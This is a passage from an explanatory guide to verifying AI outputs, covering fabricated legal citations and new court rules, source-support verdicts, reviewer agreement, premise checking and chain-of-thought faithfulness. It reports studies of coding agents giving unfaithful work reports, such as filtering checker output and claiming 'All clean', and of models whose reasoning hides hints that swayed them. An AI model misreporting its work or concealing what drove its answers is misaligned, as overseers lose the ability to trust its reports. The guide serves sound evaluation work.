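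Software can fix many dead links before a reviewer sees the output. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links and replacing bad ones, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three, with GPT-5.1 dropping from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the tool could not determine the status of about a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

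### Court filings

Law illustrates these checks well because courts publish their decisions, lawyers cite them in a standard form, and judges and opposing lawyers have reason to look them up. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free tool, Citation Lookup, that opens the case matching a given citation. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that developers can also check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations.

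A lookup catches invented cases but misses other errors. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, decided in December 2025, the Tenth Circuit found eleven citations that matched no known decision, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. A lookup would have flagged all eleven but missed two more citations, to real cases that did not support the points Moore cited them for. Moore, who was representing herself, lost the appeal on its merits, and the court dismissed it in the alternative as a sanction for her misuse of AI.

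A lookup also doesn't show whether a real case is still good law. Lawyers check that with a citator, a tool that tracks whether later decisions have overturned or weakened a case. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one.

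Some fabrications don't involve case citations. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* describes a New Mexico murder appeal in which a brief contained witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. A reviewer could catch those only by reading the trial record.

Outputs from specialized research tools need these checks too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering.

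### Is the number of court cases falling?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, mostly fake citations. It includes some cases in which a court suspected AI use without confirming it. Because the database covers only court decisions, it provides little information about fakes that no court noticed. Hicks reports that it held more than 2,000 decisions by mid-November 2026. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

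Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin has seen such cases decrease this year, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. The running totals are hard to reconcile with a fall from the 2025 level. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. That is roughly 640 for 2025, and the database has gained about 1,300 since then.

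Growth seems to have slowed during 2026. The total was 1,545 on June 4, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). That works out to about 160 new entries a month from late December to early June, and a little over 80 a month from then to mid-November. These numbers are consistent with a fall from a peak early in the year, but they are based on when Charlotin added each decision, and he may have added older decisions late. Courts also rule some time after the filing, so even a real fall in decisions would reflect how carefully people were checking months earlier.

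### What courts now require

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to adopt a rule on checking AI-assisted filings. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news report that draws on Reuters and court documents, lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI, but they must certify that a human checked the document before filing. That person has to confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. If filers don't comply, the court can disregard an argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine, and it can also discipline the lawyer.

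Critics say such rules repeat duties lawyers already have. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers made that objection. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that the duty already exists but said the court keeps seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody has checked properly, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The new rule at least specifies the checks and makes a particular person responsible for them.

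It is unclear whether certification reduces invented citations. National Law Review reports that at least 300 judges have adopted orders or local rules on AI, and that filings with hallucinated content rose dramatically over the same two years. AI use also grew quickly in that period, so the orders may have had some effect even though they didn't prevent the rise.

The rules also differ in what they cover. Florida's new state rule, as quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state courts go further and require independent verification of AI-produced evidence, which would cover invented testimony like that in the New Mexico brief. The three source checks that РАПСИ lists for the Tenth Circuit do not separately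 mention overturned decisions, so a lawyer who does only those checks could still rely on a case that a higher court has reversed.

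## Checking that the source supports the claim

A source can be real, current and easy to open and still not contain the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of AI research agents on open biomedical questions, describes an agent that put a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and cited an article by its PubMed number. That PubMed number belongs to a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but a reviewer who checked only that the cited article exists would have missed the wrong citation.

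### Finding the passage and reading around it

The reviewer first looks for the passage closest to the claim, which can take up most of the checking time. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, call a citation that leads to a forty-page report a link in name only. Searching for the claim's number or its rarest noun is usually faster than reading from the top, but the source may give the number in another form. For example, a reviewer looking for a 25% reduction may have to calculate it from two counts.

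The next step is to copy the shortest span of the source that would support the claim. This guards against two mistakes that human judges made in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained judges' verdicts with GPT-4o's on cited answers from 45 entries to TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. The judges sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage offered no support for it, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew. They also overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked the sentence as unsupported. Having to copy a span prevents the first mistake and gives a reviewer who hasn't found one a reason to read to the end.

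Some claims need more than one passage to support them. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, tells its checking model that it may combine several pieces of evidence to support a claim but must not supply a missing premise. If one page gives a company's sales and another gives its costs, together they support a claim about profit only if both cover the same year.

The reviewer then reads the text around the span and any table or footnote the span refers to. The span may be a hypothesis or a description of someone else's study, or a later sentence may limit it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, estimate that 5.3% of quotations in medical papers cite a work that only repeats a finding from another work. Software that displays a retrieved passage beside each claim saves searching, but the reviewer still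 has to read the text around the passage.

Finally, the reviewer compares the span with the claim on six points:

- **Subject.** Both should concern the same drug, law, product or event, in the same version.
- **Population.** A result in adults does not support a claim about children. It doesn't contradict one either.
- **Quantity and unit.** Baethge and Jergas mention a paper that referred to "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The number was right and the unit was wrong.
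- **Time.** The reviewer checks both the date of the finding and the period it covers.
- **Causal wording.** "Was associated with" is weaker than "reduced", and an output can swap one for the other without changing any number.
- **Qualifiers.** These include "may", "in this sample", "excluding overseas departments" and similar limits.

Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o put "according to the citation" in front of a statement and judge whether the result was accurate. A human reviewer can use the same simple test, which covers much of the work of checking that a source supports a claim.

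### Five verdicts and the borderline cases

| Verdict | When to give it | Example from the exercise trial |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains every part of the claim at the same scope and strength | "The trial included 240 older adults" |
| Partly supported | The source supports one part, or a narrower or weaker version, and conflicts with nothing in the rest | "An exercise programme cut falls by 25%" |
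| Contradicted | The source contains something that can't be true if the claim is true | "The trial lasted six months" |
| Not found in the source | The reviewer searched the source, and it neither supports the claim nor conflicts with it | "It works by improving balance" |
| Not checked | Nobody has read the source, or nobody can tell what the claim means | Any claim cited to an article the reviewer can't open |

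TREC's judges rated support on three levels, and their "no support" level included both claims that the source didn't mention and claims that it contradicted. The difference matters to a reader because a claim that is missing from its source may be true and need a better citation, but a claim that the source contradicts needs a correction or an explanation of why the source is wrong.

When two verdicts seem possible, the reviewer can write down the smallest edit that would make the claim match the source. If the edit changes only the style, the claim is supported. If it adds a qualifier or deletes part of the claim, the claim is partly supported. If it corrects a value or reverses a direction to match the source, the claim is contradicted, even if the rest is right. If it deletes the whole claim, the claim is not found in the source. A reviewer still unsure whether a claim is "supported"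 or "partly supported" should choose "partly supported" and note what is missing, because a needless note harms a reader less than a missed limitation.

"Partly supported" is the verdict easiest to misuse. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled a sentence partly supported when it only shared a theme with the passage. Requiring the judge to copy the supporting words from the passage prevents this, because a passage that only shares the topic has no such words. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, so ten partly supported sentences get the same average as five fully supported and five unsupported ones. A review should therefore report the number of claims under each verdict, since an average can hide these differences.

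Claims of absence, such as "no court has ruled on this", need their own rule. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a citation checker for legal answers, lists them as a known difficulty because there may be no passage to cite. A reviewer can mark such a claim as supported if the source reports a search that found nothing. Otherwise, the reviewer marks it "not found in the source" and notes where they looked.

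Reviewers must also judge the citation separately from the fact. *CompareDR* records the two verdicts in different fields and forbids its checker to use other sources to justify the original citation. In the vaccine example, the claim is not in the cited article, so the citation is still wrong after the reviewer finds the trial that reported the 91%. The reviewer can then mark the fact as supported and supply the right reference.

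### The exercise trial

The trial report describes 240 adults over 65, which supports C1. "Older adults" is vaguer than "adults over 65", but the change would mislead few readers, if any.

C2, "an exercise programme cut falls by 25%", takes longer:

| Point | C2 | Trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An exercise programme | The hospital's exercise programme |
| Population | Older adults | 240 adults over 65 |
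| Quantity and unit | Falls, down 25% | People who fell: 30 of 120, compared with 40 of 120 |
| Time | Not stated | 12 months |
| Causal wording | "Cut" | A difference of 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from -3.1 to 19.8 |
| Qualifiers | None | The programme "may" help |

In the exercise group, 25% of people fell, compared with 33.3% in the other group. The difference of 8.3 points is a quarter of 33.3, so 25% is a correct relative reduction in the number of people who fell. By coincidence, 25% is also the share of the exercise group who fell, so a reviewer who searched the report for "25%" might match the claim to that figure instead.

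However, the source does not give the number of falls. Suppose the 30 people who fell in the exercise group each fell twice, and the 40 who fell in the other group each fell once. The exercise group would still have 25% fewer people who fell, but it would have 50% more falls (60 compared with 40).

The word "cut" is also a problem because it implies that the programme caused a reduction. The interval runs from 19.8 points fewer people falling to 3.1 points more, so the trial is compatible with no benefit, which fits the researchers' use of "may".

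C2 was marked "not checked" pending a decision on whether it meant falls or people who fell. The reviewer can now assess it without that decision, because the source doesn't fully support either meaning. The reviewer marks C2 "partly supported" and notes both problems. "Contradicted" would be wrong, since the data are also compatible with a real reduction of 25%. An accurate version would say that 25% of the exercise group and 33% of the other group fell within 12 months, a difference too uncertain to show that the programme works.

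### How often real citations fail

Jeong audited 4,863 citations from three open-weight models and found that less than 1% were invented. The larger problem was that most of the real citations did not fully support the claim. Of the 4,649 that led to a real record, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

The main judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under audit, although it rated its own citations the worst. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6%. Both read only titles and abstracts, so details found only in the full text would look unsupported, which probably inflated the "in part" figure. This seems to have affected the wrong-paper rate less, since a further check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. In a small spot-check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer wrong papers than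 the models did. Until experts check a sample, 10% to 16% is a fair range of wrong-paper rates for these three models, but not for agents in general.

The audit also shows that errors in splitting a text into claims can look like citation errors. Because of a software fault, about 11% of the "claims" the judge first received were only fragments of references. The judge had no claim to assess in these cases, so it tended to answer that the paper gave no support. Jeong had to extract those claims again and repeat the judging.

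Reference answers written by a model can also cite sources that don't support their claims. Jeong had a model write reference answers to use as background for the scoring. Nearly all of their citations led to real papers, but the models rated about 74% of the cited papers as not supporting the claim. A team that compares outputs with an AI-written reference answer needs to check that answer first.

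Human authors also make these mistakes. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were major errors, which usually means the source seriously conflicted with the claim or did not support it at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. The major errors are the nearest match to the wrong papers in Jeong's study. By that measure the agents look somewhat worse than human authors, but the two studies defined and judged errors too differently to compare closely.

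A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited research reports and used other models to check the citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the cited sentence only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 11 and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

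The scoring method probably lowered those support scores in two ways. Scoring was all or nothing, so a partly supported sentence could fail. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may not have applied to all of them.

More searching made the models' sources less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

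Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU coordinated the study and the BBC led it. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

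The 45% is a share of answers, so a long answer counts even if only one of its claims is bad. It also includes problems other than unsupported claims, because the journalists checked for missing context and whether the assistants separated fact from opinion. The 31% for sourcing is a closer measure of whether sources support the claims. All of these figures describe the assistants of 2025.

### Where research agents lose the source

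A research agent is often several agents working in sequence. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three such systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit). They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, which let them separate the errors the agent introduced from those already in the material.

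They sorted the mistakes into four types. In a *hallucination*, the material the agent received does not fully support its sentence. In *uncited input reliance*, the material supports the sentence but came without a citation. An *uncited output* is a sentence whose citation the agent dropped. With *insufficient citations*, the agent kept some citations but left out others that the sentence needs.

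The method first has a model collect every span in the input that might support the sentence. If those spans don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. The model then removes the spans that have no citation and tests the sentence again. Finally, it keeps only the spans whose citations also appear in the sentence and tests once more. The type of error depends on the step at which the sentence loses support.

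Error rates varied greatly between agents:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher wrote each summary from all the pages a query returned, and 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. MS-Agent's searcher summarized one page at a time, and 0.9% of its sentences had one. The few faulty extracts had lost context they needed, which is also why reviewers read the text surrounding a copied span.

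Many early mistakes never reach the reader because the final report uses only some of the notes. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although its error rate was less than half the researcher's. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

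These results come from 20 research questions, and GPT-5 mini did the judging. On a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time. AI-Q and MS-Agent also used different models for different jobs, so their results don't show whether a badly designed step or a weak model is at fault.

A claim may have support elsewhere even when the cited source does not support it. Zhan and colleagues made a similar distinction when they tested six research agents on questions chosen to provoke hallucination. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7% to 21% cited a document that did not support them, although a different retrieved document did. When a citation fails, it is worth checking the neighboring citations before marking the claim as unsupported.

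Developers can reduce some of these errors. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had nearly the same effect. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gain. About three in ten sentences still lacked adequate citations.

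### Summaries that widen a finding

Many partly supported claims report a study's finding but apply it more broadly than the study justifies. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways a summary can broaden a claim.

The most common change was turning a statement about particular people into one about a whole category. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

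The next kind changes the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain type, which became "does not significantly increase" in a ChatGPT summary. The last kind turns a finding into advice, as C5 in the exercise output does by changing a programme that "may" help into one that hospitals should adopt.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted how many summaries contained such a broad conclusion and subtracted the number of originals that already had one. For ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, the excess was 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. At the top of that range, 93% of Llama's summaries had a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the medical abstracts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

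Experts who summarized the same articles for a medical newsletter did not significantly broaden the conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the experts' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have broadened the conclusions more.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. A reviewer therefore can't rely on an instruction to be accurate instead of checking.

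These figures probably overstate the number of harmful errors, because the coders counted changes in wording without judging whether the broader statement was justified. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" would count, for example, though it may be harmless when the result is well established. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their latest tests in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. The three kinds of change still make a good checklist, because a reviewer can look for a lost population, a changed tense and a new "should" in a minute or two.

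*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including broad ones with no stated limits, higher than laypeople and experts did. Models that overrate broad conclusions may therefore write too many of them.

How much it matters that a summary widens a claim depends on what the reader will do with the summary. Spitale and Germani argue that the conditions of a scientific finding are part of the finding, so a claim without them is a different claim. They concede that reading a summary that overstates a result may still be better than reading nothing, and that someone deciding whether to open a paper needs only its general direction. They warn that such a summary could later end up in a guideline or grant application, where the missing conditions matter, though they note that nobody has yet tracked this happening with AI summaries. A reviewer should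 still record what an output was for, especially because repeated rewriting can change a claim further.

### How far reviewers agree

Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment, so it helps to have two people check the same claims without seeing each other's answers. Suppose reviewers A and B each mark the same 100 claims pass or fail. Both pass 70 and both fail 15. Of the remaining 15, A alone passes 10 and B alone passes 5. Their raw agreement is 85%.

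Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both reviewers pass most claims. A passes 80 in all and B passes 75. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of claims and both fail 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, which makes 65% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

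The disagreement is easier to see among the failures. At least one reviewer failed 30 of the claims, but both failed only 15 of them. Working alone, B would have failed 10 claims that A considered sound and passed 5 that A considered faulty.

Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. If both reviewers had passed 83 claims and failed 2, with the same 15 disputes, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be only 0.13. A low kappa on a nearly error-free output may therefore mean that the sample had too few errors to show whether the reviewers can recognize them. It is best to report the four counts along with kappa.

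Most published values for similar work are higher than 0.57:

| Who was compared | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters in seven studies, from Baethge and Jergas | Errors in medical quotations | 0.73 on average, from 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Human coders, from Peters and Chin-Yee | Whether a conclusion was broad or restricted | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Human annotators, from Hirsch and colleagues | Six labels for sentences in agent reports | 0.71 |
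| Human annotators, from Zhan and colleagues | Steps and claims in agent runs | 0.83 |
| Two model judges, from Jeong | Whether a citation led to the wrong paper | 0.755 |
| Non-expert human check of model verdicts, from Jeong | The same | 0.29 and 0.51 |

The tasks differed in their labels and in how common errors were, so the values are only a rough guide. But 0.57 is below the lowest value from the seven medical studies, and a team with that result should compare its disputed claims and tighten its rules before continuing.

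High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two reviewers can make the same mistake. Zhan and colleagues' annotators discussed their differences until agreement reached 1.0, which gave the team a single set of labels but no further evidence that the labels were right. Of the two figures, only the 0.83 from before the discussion measures how consistently people apply the rules.

Partial support is often hard to judge. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges who couldn't see GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with it on 56% of 6,742 sentences. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. They agreed more on full support and no support than on partial support, and GPT-4o tended to be more generous. Agreement rose to 72% on another 4,165 sentences, where the judges could see GPT-4o's verdict. Those sentences covered different topics, which could explain the rise, but some judges may have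 deferred to the model. A second reviewer should therefore give a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

The human verdicts were not always better than GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 disputed cases to another person, who sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third of the time. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related exercise, acknowledges that the reliability of its own assessors' labels needs study.

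Model checkers seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims, and a model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model passed a claim that the researchers did not. Unclear writing explained part of the gap, since agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system that the researchers found confusing. In Jeong's spot-check, however, people flagged fewer wrong papers than the models did, so a team should measure which way its own checker errs.

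A model can still help reviewers decide where to look first. Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing the verdicts of *GANDR*'s checker. The annotators also questioned about 80% of the claims the checker flagged, and it caught 87.5% of all the claims they questioned. They worked from the checker's list of claims, so the test could not count errors in claims that the software had dropped from the list.

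## Checking the reasoning that joins the facts

An output can cite only true facts and still reach a conclusion that they don't support. In *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five research papers that AI agents had written. They checked 618 numbers and found one wrong. They also checked 179 sentences that made claims, and in four of the five papers at least one sentence claimed more than the study had shown. One abstract opened with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", where label noise means wrong labels in the training data, but the study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. A reviewer who only compared the numbers with the results would miss this error, because it lies in generalizing from one method to a whole family.

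### The premise test

A premise is a statement that has to be true for a conclusion to follow. The reviewer writes the conclusion as one sentence and lists every premise it needs, including those the output leaves unstated. To find the unstated ones, the reviewer can suppose that every cited fact is true but the conclusion is false, and ask how that could happen. For each possibility, the conclusion needs a premise that rules it out.

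The reviewer then marks each premise as sourced, assumed or missing. A premise is sourced if the reviewer has found evidence for it. It is assumed if the output gives no evidence but most readers would accept it, and missing if the conclusion needs evidence on that point and has none. Next, the reviewer looks for a rival explanation that fits the same facts and names a finding that would overturn the conclusion. If no finding could overturn it, the conclusion is either an opinion or too vague to check.

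In the exercise output, C3 ("It works by improving balance") and C5 ("Hospitals should adopt the programme") need these premises:

| Claim | Premise | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | The programme prevents falls | Missing | The trial is compatible with no benefit |
| C3 | It improves balance | Missing | The researchers did not measure balance |
| C3 | Better balance accounts for the benefit | Missing | The trial can't separate balance from the programme's other effects |
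| C5 | The programme prevents falls | Missing | As above, and the reviewer could not find the 2024 trial |
| C5 | The benefits outweigh the harms | Missing | Nine people were injured, and the output doesn't mention them |
| C5 | It is worth the money and staff time | Missing | The output gives no costs and compares no alternatives |
| C5 | Other hospitals' patients resemble those in the trial | Assumed | Plausible for adults over 65, but the trial covered one hospital |
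| C5 | Hospitals want fewer patients to fall | Assumed | Few people would dispute it |

C3 has a citation, but none of its premises has a source. Even if the programme prevents falls, stronger legs or closer attention from staff could explain the benefit just as well as better balance. A trial in which falls dropped but balance stayed the same would overturn C3.

The missing premise about harms is the most serious problem for C5. Ten fewer people fell in the exercise group than in the other group, but nine people were injured while exercising. Nobody can weigh the two without knowing how serious the falls and injuries were. The same facts would also fit a recommendation to run a larger trial first. If that trial found no reduction in falls, C5 would have no support.

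The reviewer can now rewrite both claims so that a reader sees which parts are inference:

> **C3:** The trial did not measure balance [1]. *Inference:* if the programme prevents falls, better balance may be one reason, but stronger legs or closer attention from staff could also explain it.
>
> **C5:** Nine people were injured while exercising, and the difference in falls could be due to chance [1]. *Inference:* this trial alone is too weak a reason for hospitals to adopt the programme. A larger trial that also records the severity of injuries would help them decide.

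In both versions, the citation follows the facts and not the inference, because a citation after the inference would suggest that the source draws that conclusion. A labeled inference can still be unsound, so the premises have to stay next to it, where a reader can judge them.

### Common faults

Mistaking a correlation for a cause is perhaps the most familiar error. If the hospital had let patients choose whether to join the programme, fitter people might have joined more often, and they would have fallen less often with or without the exercise. The reviewer therefore needs to know how people ended up in each group. Random assignment makes such differences less likely, though chance can still produce some.

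The same fault occurs in technical explanations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that played no sound. One agent suggested that a particular audio component might not be receiving a signal. The final report stated as fact that this component produced silence, although nobody had tested it separately from the rest of the audio system. A replacement then built successfully, but that doesn't show why the original was silent.

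C3 shows another fault, a mechanism that nobody measured. This fault is easy to miss because a plausible mechanism makes a result seem better understood. The reviewer should look for the measurement, which for C3 would be balance scores from both groups.

An output can also combine two sources to make a claim that neither supports. Suppose one study finds that a programme improves balance in people in their fifties, and another finds that people over 65 with good balance fall less. An output might cite both for the claim that the programme prevents falls in people over 65. That claim also requires that the programme improves balance in the older group and that improving someone's balance lowers their risk of falling.

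Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". This left one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The agent's filter would have hidden error messages, so their absence was very weak evidence that the code had no errors. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the exercise trial by concluding that the programme fails, when the result is too uncertain to show either that it works or that it doesn't.

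Errors of scope, like the one about linear classifiers, are hard for an AI checker to catch when it works from a list of approved claims. Nguyen and Bagci gave their checker such a list, and it passed a sentence about "a linear classifier" because it matched it to an approved claim about logistic regression. Without the list, the same checker flagged the sentence. They then had the checker first write down what each study had not tested, and only then judge the sentences. It caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable ones. They designed this fix after seeing the errors, so it may do less well on new papers. A human reviewer can also write down what a study did not test, which takes a few minutes, starting with the populations, methods and settings it left out.

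A bad inference can also become a premise for later work. Zhan and colleagues found that 0.2% to 1.8% of the steps their research agents planned relied on an earlier hallucinated claim. The rate is low, even on questions chosen to provoke hallucination, but one such step can misdirect later searches. When a premise is itself an inference, the reviewer has to trace it to sourced facts.

### Redoing the calculations

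A reviewer should redo each calculation from the figures in the source, because the output may have copied them wrongly. Simple arithmetic can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

A correct calculation can still mislead. Take the earlier example of an added claim, that a hospital with 1,200 such patients would see 100 fewer of them fall each year. The source figures give:

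40/120 − 30/120 = 8.3 percentage points, and 1,200 × 8.3% = 100

The arithmetic is right, but it uses only the trial's central estimate. The ends of the interval, -3.1 and 19.8 points, give a range from 37 more people falling to 238 fewer. The same scaling gives 90 people injured while exercising (9/120 × 1,200). A reviewer who redoes the calculation should therefore report the final number as a range and include the harms.

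Sometimes a number appears in the source but measures something other than what the sentence claims. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the value anywhere in the files would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The reviewer has to find which experiment produced the number and check that the sentence describes that experiment.

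A number that can't be traced may still be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automated checker that confirmed 85 claims, and human annotators could trace 78 of those. But the annotators could also trace most of the claims the checker had failed to confirm, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. A number that software can't match should be marked "not checked" and sent to a person.

Researchers developed arithmetic checks for papers written by people long before AI agents wrote any. The tool statcheck recomputes p-values from the test results printed beside them. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount, a 2016 study used it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible for the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so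 an average of 3.47 must be wrong. Both checks work without the raw data, but they can't detect a consistent set of numbers from the wrong experiment.

### Why a model's explanation is not evidence for its answer

A reviewer who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it, but the explanation is also model output, so its claims need the same checks. Many models also display a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Even if it does, the answer may still be wrong because the method was bad.

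Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer, which is different from being faithful to a source. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the prompt should influence the answer through the written reasoning. If it can also influence the answer directly, the reasoning may look complete while the model relies on something the text never mentions.

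*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several early tests that changed a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Researchers asked for the answer without reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Other researchers put a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and found that models often followed the cue without mentioning it.

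In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested this on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned one, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of openness.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints of six kinds. When a hint changed an answer, Young used text matching and model judges to check whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some models can therefore do much better than the two that Chen and colleagues tested, but even the best one failed to acknowledge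 the hint in about a tenth of these cases.

A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This measure is crude, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Still, a reviewer who receives only the answer and a short explanation probably sees less of what influenced the model than these experiments showed.

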